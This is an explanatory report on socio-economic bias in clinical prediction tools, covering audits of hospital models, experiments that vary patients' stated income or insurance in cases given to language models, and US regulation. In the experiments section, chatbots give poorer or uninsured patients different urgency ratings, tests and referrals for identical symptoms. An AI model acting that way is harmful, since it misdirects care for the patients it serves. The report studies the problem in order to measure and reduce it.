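| Share of later hospital patients it flagged | 46.2% | 27.1% |
| Share of flagged patients who had a stay | 26.0% | 17.9% |
| AUC | 0.77 | 0.77 |

In the poorest areas, the model flagged a larger share of all patients, and of those who later went into hospital, than elsewhere. But patients there had to be at higher risk to get the same score. At a mid-scale score, their odds of an unplanned hospital stay were about 20% higher than those of patients in the best-off areas. The model overstated nearly everyone's risk because its developers had trained it on equal numbers of people with and without a hospital or emergency visit, but it overstated the risk less in poor areas.

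The problem seems to be the inputs. Emergency visits and hospital stays are common among poorer patients, so using them as the label does not obviously disadvantage these patients, but the model's 31 inputs missed part of their risk. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to social conditions that the inputs do not capture, complex health needs, and bias among care providers. This is the extra-risk problem in a model already in use, though it is milder than in the Scottish heart-risk scores.

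Gupta and colleagues kept the cut-off at 60 and changed the way staff contact patients. Some patients had said that other demands on their time made it hard to answer the phone, so staff now call at different times of the month. The audit did not measure whether more people from poor areas joined the programme as a result. It also excluded the 21.6% of patients with missing data, some of whom had no address on file and so no neighbourhood score. Gupta and colleagues found no substantive differences between these patients and the rest, but people without an address are likely to include some of the poorest.

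### Readmission scores by income

Hospitals also score patients at discharge for their risk of readmission within 30 days, so that staff can follow up with those at highest risk. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* applied three widely known scores to past hospital stays in Maryland and Florida. Two of them, LACE and HOSPITAL, are short checklists. The third is a model from the federal agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans. The Maryland results follow.

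| | Low-income patients | Other patients | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual readmissions | 12.7% | 10.6% | 1.20 |
| LACE: share at high risk | 17.6% | 12.9% | 1.37 |
| HOSPITAL: share at high risk | 14.3% | 10.8% | 1.32 |
| Federal model: predicted risk | 10.7% | 10.4% | 1.03 |
| Federal model after retraining: predicted risk | 15.5% | 14.3% | 1.08 |

The federal model predicted almost the same readmission risk for low-income patients as for other patients, although low-income patients were readmitted a fifth more often. Retraining the model closed only a small part of the gap, and the pattern in Florida was similar. A hospital that used this model to choose which patients to follow up would give poorer patients less help than their readmission rate justifies.

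The two checklists rated many more low-income patients as high-risk. This does not prove that they exaggerate poorer patients' risk, because a cut-off magnifies differences in average risk. LACE counts recent emergency visits, a path-dependent variable that works in poorer patients' favour here because they tend to have more of these visits. All of these results come from applying the scores to old records, so they do not show which patients the hospitals helped.

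### Postcode and length of stay in Chicago

A model can also predict correctly and still direct help to the wrong people. At the end of 2017, data scientists at the University of Chicago's hospital system began building a model to predict how long patients would stay. The hospital planned to give the patients most likely to go home early a case manager, who would remove anything that might delay their discharge. The scientists started with clinical data from the previous three years. When they added other information, ZIP code was one of the best predictors, as Nordling reported in *A fairer way forward for AI in health care*.

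Patients from poor and mostly Black neighbourhoods stayed in hospital longer. The team could not tell why. Nordling writes that the patients may have arrived more seriously ill or been less likely to get the drugs they needed. The model with ZIP code would have sent case managers mainly to white, better-educated and wealthier patients. Marshall Chin, a doctor who worked on the project, describes it in the University of Chicago's *How algorithms can create inequality in health care*.

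Suppose two patients have had the same operation, and the model predicts a five-day stay for each from clinical data alone. With ZIP code added, it predicts four days for the patient from a rich area and six for the one from a poor area. The case manager goes to the first patient, although the second probably has more obstacles for a case manager to remove. The label accurately recorded how long people stayed. The harm would have come from combining ZIP code with a rule that assigned case managers to patients with short predicted stays. If the hospital had assigned them to patients with the longest predicted stays, the same input would have directed help towards poor neighbourhoods.

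The analysts caught the problem before the hospital used the model. They took it to the hospital's diversity and equity committee, and together they began to set up formal checks for later projects. Chin suggests adjusting the thresholds in such cases so that each group gets an equal share of the case managers' time.

Chin points out that poorer patients may go to the university hospital for one illness and to Cook County's public hospital for another, so the university's records of them are less complete. Predictions built on those records are likely to be less accurate for poorer patients even if the model does not use ZIP codes.

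### Missed appointments

Clinics lose money when patients miss appointments, so many book two people into one slot. Suppose appointments last 20 minutes and a clinic must choose which of two pairs of patients to double-book. If each patient in the first pair has a 50% chance of missing the appointment, both come 25% of the time, and the expected wait is 5 minutes. If each patient in the second pair has a 10% chance, both come 81% of the time, and the expected wait is about 16 minutes. A clinic that wants to keep waiting times down will double-book the first pair. Patients in that pair who come then wait longer than other people, because patients like them often miss appointments.

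In *Overbooked and Overlooked*, Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2021) studied this effect with data from a large specialty clinic whose Black patients missed more appointments than others. With the best existing scheduling methods, Black patients would wait about 30% longer than other patients. This figure comes from running those methods on the clinic's data, not from measured waits. The label is accurate, since these patients did miss appointments, but the way the clinic uses the prediction harms them.

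Removing sensitive inputs from the model did not help much. Healthcare IT News reports that the waiting gap remained after the researchers removed socio-economic factors from the data. Samorani and colleagues also tried scheduling methods that ignored race, and none was both fair and efficient. The only method that succeeded used race to minimise the wait of whichever racial group would otherwise wait longest. It removed the gap at about the same cost to the clinic. *New Research Shows How to Overcome Racial Bias in Healthcare Systems* (2021), from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, suggests applying the method to socio-economic groups. A clinic would then need to know its patients' SES, at least when it draws up the schedule.

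*Patient Versus Algorithm* (The Regulatory Review, 2023) describes a tool from Epic, a large supplier of medical record software, that used previous missed appointments as an input. The tool apparently encouraged clinics to double-book low-income patients, who have more trouble arranging transport, childcare and time off work. Longer waits could then lead these patients to miss more appointments, which would raise their scores again. The article presents this as an allegation and does not include the number of patients affected.

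Sara Murray and two other doctors at the University of California, San Francisco, published a case study in 2020 of a model in a commercial record system. According to HealthLeaders, the model used personal characteristics such as ethnicity, financial class, religion and body mass index to predict who would miss an appointment. Murray said the organisation lost about 250,000 appointment slots a year, so it had a real reason to want predictions. The case study criticises the choice of inputs and does not measure harm to patients.

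Clinics can also use no-show predictions to help patients attend. MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, built a model in its Epic record system to identify adult patients with at least a 15% chance of missing an appointment. Between January and September 2022, staff phoned a random selection of them, according to Medical Xpress (2023). The researchers chose phone calls partly because patients from minority groups have less reliable internet access and are less likely to use the online patient portal. A high score brought a patient extra attention, so a model that overstated poorer patients' risk would not have harmed them.

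### Age and palliative care

Some hospitals use a model to decide when to suggest palliative care, which relieves the symptoms of serious illness and helps patients and families to plan. In *Evaluating equity in performance of an electronic health record-based 6-month mortality risk*, Teeple, Chivers and colleagues (2023) used 58,464 admissions of 41,327 adults to three urban hospitals in 2017 to test a model that estimates the risk of death within six months.

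The model's false negative rate, the share of patients who died that it had failed to flag, was 4.9 percentage points higher for Black patients than for white patients. Its false positive rate, the share of survivors it flagged, was 6.0 points lower for Black patients, and its overall accuracy was 5.1 points higher. The pattern was similar for Hispanic patients, younger patients, people with Medicaid or no insurance on file, and people from poor ZIP codes. Neither the AUC nor calibration differed consistently between groups, so a developer who checked only those two measures would have missed these disparities.

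Age may explain this, because it had the second-largest effect in the model and Black patients were younger on average than white patients. As a hypothetical example, suppose patients aged 80 have a 35% risk of death and patients aged 55 have a 15% risk, whatever their income, and the hospital offers palliative care to patients with a predicted risk of at least 30%. If 70 of 100 richer patients are aged 80, compared with 40 of 100 poorer patients, and the rest are 55, then even with accurate predictions the hospital would offer palliative care to 70 of the richer patients and 40 of the poorer ones.

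| | Richer patients | Poorer patients |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among patients aged 80 (all flagged) | 24.5 | 14 |
| Deaths among patients aged 55 (none flagged) | 4.5 | 9 |
| False negative rate | 16% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 64% | 34% |
| Accuracy | 50% | 65% |

The model in this example predicts everyone's risk accurately, but it misses a far larger share of the poorer patients who die. This could be defended on the grounds that every patient above a 30% risk is offered a palliative consultation. But the model is meant to reach people near the end of life, and poorer people reach that point at younger ages. A lower threshold for younger patients would flag more of those who will die, but it would also lead to more consultations with people who will survive. An unnecessary consultation does a patient little harm, so the main drawback would be the extra time required of the palliative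 team.

Death is a fairly reliable label, and age is a biomedical fact that does not depend on past care. The error arose from how age, the threshold and the patients' circumstances combined. Teeple and colleagues suggested age as a possible mechanism but did not show that it explains the whole difference. Their audit compared predictions with deaths and did not track who received palliative care.

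*Prediction of Influenza Complications*, a 2022 study, directly tested the effect of age on a different model, which identified patients at risk of severe flu. Overall, the model was more sensitive for white patients than for Black patients. Among people of the same age, its sensitivity was 41.6% for white patients and 40.3% for Black patients, a difference that could have been due to chance. Flagging everyone over 65 would have favoured white patients much more strongly than the model did. The model was most sensitive for people on Medicare, then for people recently on Medicaid, and least sensitive for people with commercial insurance. So a model that favours older people does not always have the lowest sensitivity for poorer patients.

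### Children with incomplete records

Age cannot explain every gap between richer and poorer patients. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health*, a 2026 review of research on low-income patients in the United States, describes an audit by Juhn and colleagues of models that predict asthma in children. The balanced error rate, which is the average of the false negative and false positive rates, was 35% higher for children in the lowest quarter of SES than for better-off children.

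The inputs were probably at fault. Relevant records were missing for 41% of the poorer children and 24% of the others, and the review attributes part of the difference in errors to these gaps. If the gaps also biased the labels, the true difference in errors could be larger than 35%.

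## Experiments that change only the patient's stated circumstances

Audits compare real patients, and poorer patients differ from richer ones in age, illness and how complete their records are. An experiment can remove those differences. A researcher copies one written case, varies only a phrase such as "uninsured" or "lives in public housing", and gives every copy to the same model. Because the clinical facts are identical, any consistent change in the advice comes from the phrase.

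Most recent experiments of this kind test large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models produce text rather than a fixed estimate of risk, but patients and hospitals have begun to use them for similar decisions, such as how urgently someone needs care.

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so researchers run each copy of a case more than once or switch off the randomness. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate the urgency of children's emergency visits on a five-level scale. They first ran 352 unaltered cases five times each. They excluded one model, MedGemma-4B-PT, because it gave the same rating all five times for only 3.7% of cases.

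The result also depends on which cases are compared. For one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, stating that a child had private insurance lowered the urgency rating in 18.5% of cases and raised it in 1.4%. Stating that the child was uninsured lowered it in 14.5% and raised it in 5.1%. Both labels tended to make a child seem less urgent than the unlabelled case, but the uninsured child was still rated more urgent than the insured one.

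### The 2025 study of nine models

The best-known experiment, by Mahmud Omar and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York, appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. They gave 1,000 emergency department cases to nine models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025). TechTarget reports that half of the cases were real and half synthetic, and that each appeared once without a label and again with 31 different identities.

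Models recommended CT and MRI scans significantly more often for patients labelled as high-income. They often recommended basic tests or no tests for low- and middle-income patients. They recommended urgent care, invasive procedures and mental health assessment more often for patients labelled as homeless. Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025) reports that the main differences remained after correction for multiple comparisons, and that neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines supported differences of that size.

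The researchers compared the recommendations with a baseline from physicians and with each model's answers to the unlabelled case, because a gap in scans could mean that richer patients got too many or that poorer patients got too few. Extra care also isn't always a benefit. For example, a homeless patient with chest pain gains little from a psychiatric assessment that nobody would have suggested for a patient with a home.

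### Later models

The same group then tested GPT-5 on 500 emergency cases in *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) and found no improvement over GPT-4o. GPT-5 assigned higher urgency but recommended less advanced testing for several disadvantaged groups.

Other experiments show that the direction of the effect depends on the kind of case. *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* (2025) tested ten models on cases of digestive illness. The odds that a model recommended a mental health assessment were 49% higher for low-income patients and 48% higher for unemployed patients than for unlabelled control patients. If a model recommended the assessment for 20% of the control patients, either increase would raise the share to about 27%.

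*Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness* (Tessler, Omar and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 100 invented cases and found nearly the reverse. Homelessness lowered mental health referrals by 7.7 percentage points, and low income raised recommendations for brain imaging by 4.0 points. The differences shrank when the case contained clearer diagnostic information. A hospital that checks a model on chest pain therefore cannot assume the same pattern, or even the same direction, for dizziness.

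*Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (Wong, 2026) tested three models in common use in June 2026 on a single patient with two weeks of headache, blurred vision and morning nausea. These symptoms can mean raised pressure inside the skull, so anyone who has them needs urgent assessment. Wong added one sentence about insurance, work or housing and ran each version 30 times per model. The table shows how often each model sent the patient to the emergency department.

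| Model | Lowest share | Highest share | Gap | Gap after an instruction to ignore circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 23% (lives in a "nicer" postcode) | 73% (public housing) | 50 points | 17 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63% (private insurance) | 100% (uninsured) | 37 points | 0 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 87% (two jobs, no insurance) | 100% (uninsured) | 13 points | 7 points |

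Gemini and Claude were less likely to send the better-off patient to the emergency department. GPT-5.4-mini's gap is weak evidence that wealth had any effect, because it is a difference of four answers out of 30 between two uninsured patients. Gemini was the only model whose advice also shifted reliably when the patient gave only a ZIP code.

Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer tool, soon after its launch in January 2026, using 60 cases in 16 versions each (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*). Some versions mentioned barriers to care, such as a lack of insurance or transport (Mount Sinai, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*, 2026). These barriers had no significant effect on the tool's recommendations, but with 960 answers in all, the test could have missed a difference large enough to affect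 care. The tool also rated 52% of true emergencies as less urgent than they were.

### Instructions and extra training

The simplest remedy is to instruct the model to ignore a patient's circumstances. In the 2025 Mount Sinai experiment, this reduced bias in 67% of GPT-4o's cases, according to UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*. Wong's instruction eliminated Claude's gap and reduced Gemini's to about a third of its original size.

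In *Is it possible to vaccinate AI against bias?*, Bhansali, Westover and Goldenholz (2025) tested six models in late 2025 with an instruction to think about the diagnosis after removing all irrelevant facts. In one of their two cases, a patient has had three episodes of collapse and shaking, with normal brain tests, and the correct diagnosis is epilepsy. The patient is a male banker from Texas in the richer version and an undocumented woman from Mexico in dirty clothes in the poorer one. The table shows how often each model was correct in ten attempts.

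| Model | Richer patient | Poorer patient | Richer patient, with instruction | Poorer patient, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 40% | 0% | 80% | 30% |
| Grok 4.1 | 60% | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 20% | 0% |

The average gap fell from 45 points to 27, but a gap can also be small because a model misdiagnoses both patients. Claude Opus 4.5 had no gap at the start because it was wrong every time, and Grok 4.1's gap closed mainly because it got the banker's diagnosis wrong. The experiment changed the patient's sex and nationality as well as their wealth. Functional seizures resemble epilepsy but do not come from abnormal electrical activity in the brain. Doctors diagnose them more often in women, so sex alone could explain part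 of the difference.

Mardian and Liu (2026), in *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts*, added one sentence about equity to medical exam questions and gave them to 47 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The share of answers that mentioned a race, income or other characteristic not given in the question rose from 0.7% to 33.1%. About half of these additions concerned socio-economic status. Most additions were general remarks about populations, but in 2.4% of all answers the addition changed the chosen option, nearly always to a wrong one. Overall accuracy fell by only 0.8 points, so the models would probably have answered many of those questions wrongly anyway.

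Aljohani and colleagues instructed their models to ignore insurance, income and housing, but the ratings still changed. They then gave Qwen2.5-7B extra training on about 117,000 synthetic cases, each labelled with a nurse's urgency rating. Across all the phrases they tested, the share of ratings that changed fell from 16.0% to 5.3%. Using a larger model did not solve the problem, as GPT-OSS-120B changed its rating in 57% of cases when the added phrase concerned socio-economic or living conditions.

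A model could score well on this test by ignoring everything added to a case. To rule that out, Aljohani and colleagues also added urgent findings. The retrained model raised the urgency every time they added an active seizure, up from 86% before training. It was also stable on a second set of 245 handbook-style cases, but that result is less convincing because its training data included 245 cases of that type, which may be the same ones.

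The nurses' ratings, which serve as the training labels, may contain the inequity that the training is supposed to remove. Aljohani and colleagues cite studies in which triage levels differed by insurance status. A model can learn to ignore the word "uninsured" and still underrate symptoms or visit patterns common among uninsured children.

### Doctors given altered cases

In *Do poor patients suffer from inaccurate diagnoses more than well-to-do patients?*, Al Alwan, Magzoub and colleagues (2019) gave 12 written cases to 45 trainee doctors in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia. Each doctor saw four patients described as rich, four described as poor and four with no social description. No doctor saw the same illness twice. On a scale from 0 to 1, average diagnostic accuracy was 0.52 for rich patients, 0.48 for poor ones and 0.54 for those with no social description. These differences were not significant,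 and doctors spent no less time on poor patients.

Al Alwan and colleagues' experiment is too small to support their conclusion that there is no reason to believe doctors are prejudiced against poor patients. By a rough calculation from the published averages and their spread, accuracy for poor patients could plausibly be anywhere from 14 points lower than for rich patients to 6 points higher. The doctors also gave only a diagnosis, whereas the 2025 differences between language models appeared in tests, urgency and referrals.

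Two earlier experiments that Al Alwan and colleagues describe also found no effect of socio-economic status. In one, primary care doctors watched videos of actors with symptoms of heart disease, and their diagnoses and plans differed by the patient's sex but not by class. In the other, the same Saudi group showed trainee doctors a photograph of each patient in either shabby or expensive clothes. By contrast, *Unconscious bias in students of health professions* cites a review that found many studies of unconscious bias among health professionals, including bias by socio-economic status.

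One comparison suggests that the gap in accuracy between rich and poor patients can be larger for language models than for doctors. The Saudi cases included an unemployed man whose dirty clothes smell bad, described much like the woman in the epilepsy case. The gap was 4 points for the doctors and 45 for the six models. The comparison is loose, because the models' figure comes from one case in which sex and nationality also changed.

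In other experiments, the models do not seem to copy doctors' biases. Wong points out that studies of real emergency departments mostly find too little treatment for poorer patients, whereas the models in the headache experiment sent poorer patients to the emergency department more often. The review *Leveraging chatbots for enhanced decision-making* cites research in which chatbots avoided socio-economic biases sometimes seen in primary care doctors. The same model could therefore reduce a human bias in one decision and introduce a new one in another.

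### When a difference is justified

A doctor who learns that a patient has no insurance may ask what they can afford and prescribe a cheaper drug that works almost as well. The doctor still considers the illness equally serious, and the patient can object to the change. If the doctor instead drops a scan without mentioning it, the patient can't object because they don't know it was an option.

Wong asked each model for a severity score as well as an action, to separate the label's effect on the assessment of danger from its effect on the plan. The label barely changed Gemini's average severity score, which stayed between 7.8 and 8.0 out of 10 for every patient. But it did change the plan, and the share Gemini sent to the emergency department ranged from 23% to 73%.

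A reasonable argument for such a change is that American emergency departments must treat people whether or not they can pay, while advice to see a specialist next week is useless to someone who cannot get an appointment. Wong accepts this but objects that the models rarely cited access to care as a reason, so neither patient nor doctor could correct a false assumption. The argument also does not explain why a model should send only 23% of patients from wealthier postcodes to the emergency department when their symptoms warrant urgent assessment in anyone.

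Aljohani and colleagues treated insurance, income and housing as irrelevant to urgency, but accepted that a recent hospital stay or concerns about safety at home might matter. In the original Qwen2.5-7B, concerns about safety at home raised the urgency rating in 33% of cases, which many clinicians would defend. Whether a circumstance is relevant also depends on the decision. Homelessness affects whether a child with breathing problems can safely leave hospital that night, but it does not make the child's breathing worse at triage.

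Most of these experiments required the model to choose from a few set answers, which left no room for a question about cost. A better test would allow such questions. A researcher could also use a less urgent case than Wong's and add that a free clinic will see the patient tomorrow. If the gap between insured and uninsured patients then disappeared, expected difficulty getting follow-up care would be a likely cause, but if it remained, the insurance label itself would be more likely.

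### From written cases to real patients

The Scottish heart study showed that people in deprived areas can be at higher risk than their measurements suggest, so a model that rated the poorer of two patients with the same measurements as more urgent could be right. Changing only a patient's stated circumstances can show that those circumstances influence the model's advice, but judging whether that influence is an error requires data on what happened to real patients.

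These experiments also miss the main way poverty distorts predictions, which is by changing what is in the patient's record. Both copies of a case contain the same test results and history, whereas a real uninsured patient may have no recent tests. A model could pass every experiment in this section and still underestimate that patient's risk. Tessler and colleagues found that clearer information shrinks the gaps, so the gaps may be wider for poorer patients, whose records often contain less information.

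Real notes also describe patients in more loaded terms than "low income". *Artificial Intolerance* (2026) tested nine models on medical notes with stigmatising language added. All nine shifted towards less intensive treatment, much as doctors did in earlier research. An experiment that adds only a neutral label would miss this effect.

Written cases also don't show whether a doctor would follow the advice or whether the patient would receive the scan. Researchers can use the same design with real clinics. In an example from *Secret shopper studies*, callers telephone American urgent care centres about a father with symptoms of a strangulated hernia, which is an emergency. They call each centre twice, once saying he has private insurance and once saying he has Medicaid, and record whether it will see him.

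## What anti-discrimination and AI law requires

Developers that include socio-economic status (SES) in a clinical prediction model, and hospitals that use the model, face three regulatory risks. A court or regulator may find that the model led to unlawful discrimination and order compensation, changes or a cut in public funding. A regulator may refuse to approve the software, which keeps it off the market, or withdraw a certificate it needs. Changes in the rules may also force a developer to redesign a model that complied when it was built.

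US federal health law does not list SES as a protected ground. Federal anti-discrimination law would not forbid a model that gave poorer patients less help if poverty in that setting had no connection with any protected ground. The legal risk arises mainly when SES stands in for race, disability or another protected ground.

| Law | Listed grounds | Is SES among them? |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act (United States) | Race, colour, national origin, sex, age, disability | No |
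| Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 (United States) | Race, colour, national origin | No |
| Article 21 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights (European Union) | An open list, including sex, race, social origin, property, birth, disability and age | In part |
| Equality Act 2010 (Great Britain) | Age, disability, gender reassignment, marriage and civil partnership, pregnancy and maternity, race, religion or belief, sex, sexual orientation | No, but some public bodies have a separate duty |

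### Variables that stand in for a protected ground

Insurance type is the clearest example of an input that can indicate a protected characteristic. A model that uses "has Medicare" as an input is indirectly using age or disability, because most Americans on Medicare qualify by being 65 or older and the rest by having a long-term disability or serious illness. Unemployment can also indicate disability, since many of the unemployed people in the Baltimore study were out of work because of poor health. An address can indicate race where people of different races live apart.

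Socio-economic variables can lead to two kinds of discrimination claim. Proxy discrimination means using a neutral-looking variable in place of a protected ground, as when a clinic turns away people from one ZIP code to exclude Black patients. In a disparate impact claim, a neutral rule is discriminatory because of its unequal effects, and no proof of intent is needed.

A prediction model fits awkwardly into either category. It may not be designed to use race, but it may give weight to a ZIP code partly because ZIP code correlates with race. Whether that is unlawful depends on how far the law covers discriminatory effects, which changed in the United States in 2026.

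### Section 1557 and clinical tools

Section 1557 bars discrimination in any health programme that receives federal money, which includes almost every American hospital. The Office for Civil Rights, or OCR, enforces it within the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). In May 2024 the office issued a rule with a section on clinical tools, numbered 45 CFR 92.210, which sets out three duties:

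- A hospital, insurer or other covered body must not discriminate on any of the six grounds through its use of "patient care decision support tools".
- It must make reasonable efforts, on a continuing basis, to identify the tools it uses whose inputs measure one of the six grounds.
- For each tool it identifies, it must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination that results from using the tool.

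The last two duties began 300 days after the rule took effect, on 1 May 2025.

The definition of a tool is broad enough to cover AI, calculators, paper flowcharts for rationing ventilators, and the software that insurers use to approve treatment in advance. It excludes billing, staffing and patient scheduling tools unrelated to clinical decisions, so 92.210 probably does not cover the overbooking methods that would make Black patients wait longer. OCR knew of research suggesting that scheduling tools can lead to rushed care for poorer patients, and asked the public whether it should widen the rule to cover such tools.

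In the preamble, OCR wrote that Section 1557 prohibits proxy discrimination as a general principle. But it did not require hospitals to find every tool that uses an indirect measure of race or disability, because there are too many such measures. It only told them to be cautious with tools already known to use one. Hospitals must therefore identify a model that uses race as an input, but not one that uses an area deprivation score, though the ban on discrimination applies to both.

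The duty to identify tools covers those that use age or sex, because both are protected grounds. Age is the most common input in clinical models, so a hospital that follows the rule has to list nearly all of them. PREVENT belongs on the list because it uses age and sex, although its developers removed race.

Once a tool is on the list, the hospital must address the risk of discrimination "resulting from the tool's use", and the rule does not limit that risk to the input that caused the tool to be listed. Under this wording, a hospital that lists PREVENT because of age should also check whether PREVENT's optional deprivation index disadvantages a racial group. OCR did not discuss this situation, but it explained that the effort may vary with the input. It regards race as highly suspect, whereas for age a hospital may only need to show that the variable has a sound clinical basis.

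OCR uses kidney function equations as an example of how to reduce risk. An older equation adjusted its result for race, so Black patients needed more advanced kidney failure than other patients to qualify for the same care. A hospital could switch to the newer equation without race, or make sure staff follow proper procedures when they use the old one. OCR declined to require any particular measure. Written policies, staff training and monitoring are all ways to comply.

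### What a hospital has to know

Hospitals buy most of their models and often cannot see how they work. Several commenters told OCR that hospitals could not audit every algorithm they use and should not be liable for discrimination they did not know about. OCR responded by requiring reasonable effort. It considers the hospital's size and resources, whether the hospital used the tool as its developer intended or customised it, what the developer disclosed, and whether the hospital has a process for evaluating tools. A large hospital with an IT department and a health equity officer has to do more than a small practice.

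A hospital does not have to obtain a model's training data. But if it has reason to believe that a tool uses a protected characteristic, or should know that the tool could discriminate, it should check public sources or ask the developer. OCR named medical journals, reliable news reports and notices from professional associations as places where a hospital might learn of a risk.

This gives published audits some legal weight. Commenters on the rule raised the problem of algorithms that use spending as a proxy for health need, which Obermeyer and colleagues had documented. A hospital that still uses such an algorithm would find it hard to argue that it could not have known about the problem.

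Some commenters wanted software companies to share the liability, and one asked for a safe harbour for hospitals that use a tool for its intended purpose. OCR wrote that each covered entity is responsible for its own compliance, whatever the developer's liability. A developer that is not subject to Section 1557 has no duty under it, so the hospital carries the legal risk for a tool it did not design. The hospital can use a contract to shift some of the cost to the developer.

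OCR confirmed that the rule allows hospitals to use tools that identify and address health disparities, provided the use does not itself discriminate on a listed ground. SES is not listed, so a hospital can give poorer patients higher priority without having to justify the distinction between rich and poor under Section 1557.

Patients have little chance of discovering a violation. Many commenters asked OCR to make hospitals tell patients which tools they use and what data went into them. OCR declined because of the cost and because hospitals change tools often, although it called disclosure good practice. It promised to investigate complaints case by case and conduct its own compliance reviews. During the COVID-19 pandemic, its work led six states to revise their guidelines for rationing care, but those guidelines were public, whereas the workings of a commercial model usually are not.

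On 22 October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts of the rule that extended sex discrimination to gender identity, but not the section on clinical tools. In June 2026 HHS, under a new government, announced in the Federal Register that it would not enforce the parts struck down and that the other provisions remained in force.

### The end of disparate-impact liability under Title VI

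Title VI bars discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes with federal funding. Until 2026, HHS regulations under Title VI also barred practices with a discriminatory effect, whatever their purpose. Only the government could enforce those provisions, because the Supreme Court decided in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private individuals, such as patients, cannot sue under them.

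On 23 July 2026, HHS announced a final rule that immediately ended disparate-impact liability under Title VI. HHS argued that the statute prohibits only intentional discrimination, and that the old provisions encouraged hospitals and other recipients to balance outcomes by race to avoid enforcement. HHS will still consider statistical disparities, along with other evidence, when judging whether discrimination was intentional.

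Evidence beyond the disparity itself now matters most. Suppose a hospital adds ZIP code to a model, and the share of Black patients who receive a service falls by a third. If emails show that managers expected this and chose ZIP code for that reason, the disparity helps prove intent. If analysts warned about the fall and managers kept ZIP code because it improved the AUC, the case for intent is much weaker. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court held that intent means acting because of the effect on a group, not merely in spite of it. Most prediction models that disadvantage Black patients are closer to the second situation, because the developer was trying to predict cost or length of stay.

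The change probably weakens Section 1557 as well. The 2024 rule adopts the specific prohibitions in the Title VI regulations, so a racial effect that no longer violates those regulations is less likely to violate Section 1557. The age and disability regulations have their own effects-based provisions, which the Title VI rule did not remove. An economic variable that acts as a proxy for disability may therefore now carry more legal risk under federal law than one that acts as a proxy for race.

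Courts have not settled how large that risk is. In *Doe v. BlueCross BlueShield of Tennessee* (2019), the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit rejected disparate-impact claims by disabled patients. A year later, in *Doe v. CVS Pharmacy*, the Ninth Circuit allowed patients to argue that a neutral insurance rule denied them meaningful access to a benefit.

The new rule also affects methods for correcting bias. The scheduling method that removed the gap in waiting times between Black and other patients used race to do so. HHS has criticized racial balancing, so it would probably view such a method with suspicion, even though the method was designed to treat the groups equally. Using SES instead is legally safer, because courts have applied a lenient test to distinctions by wealth since *San Antonio v. Rodriguez* (1973). A hospital could, for example, lower the threshold for lung cancer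 screening in deprived areas.

In July 2025 the Justice Department issued guidance to recipients of federal money that treats geographic targeting as unlawful when the areas are chosen for their racial make-up. The guidance does not bind courts, but a hospital that uses an area deprivation score would be wise to record its medical reasons, such as higher rates of disease in deprived areas among patients with the same measured risk.

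### The duty to disclose social data, and its repeal

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), another part of HHS, certifies electronic record software. Hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes, so the certification rules apply to most of the market. In January 2024 ONC published a rule that required developers of certified software to give users a set of facts about the prediction tools they supplied.

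HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), from a health technology association, shows that these "source attributes" included a tool's use of demographic data and of data on social determinants of health (living conditions such as housing and income), its intended and unsuitable uses, and a description of its training data. Developers had to provide this information in plain language by the end of 2024. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on the later repeal, predictive tools had 31 attributes, including who paid for the tool and how well it performed.

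The rule did not restrict the use of SES, but it let a hospital find out whether a model used SES without inspecting the model itself. When OCR wrote the Section 1557 rule four months later, it expected developers' disclosures to complement the hospital's own duty, and it cited them when it declined to make hospitals tell patients about training data.

ONC proposed to abolish the requirement in December 2025. Its reasons, set out in the Federal Register (2025), included these:

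- Software companies had reported that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the information. ONC had seen no public evidence that a single doctor, nurse or administrator had opened it.
- ONC had once estimated that better choices of sepsis models could save up to $3 billion over ten years, and found no sign of these benefits.
- The duty applied to certified record software but not to other companies that sold similar AI tools.
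- The president had ordered agencies to remove rules that stood in the way of American leadership in AI.

The third reason is a fair criticism, though it could equally support a wider duty. The evidence on use is weak because the requirement had applied for less than a year when ONC wrote the proposal, and the reports about clinicians came from the companies that bore the cost. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of public comments opposed the removal. It also reports that some commenters pointed out that the information was meant for the teams that choose and monitor a hospital's software, so doctors would have little reason to read it during a shift.

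ONC published its final rule on 28 October 2026. *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (ONC, 2026) presents the changes as a way to reduce the burden on developers and promote innovation. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the rule removes the requirements to display source attributes, to manage the risks of predictive tools, and to keep the source attributes and risk management up to date.

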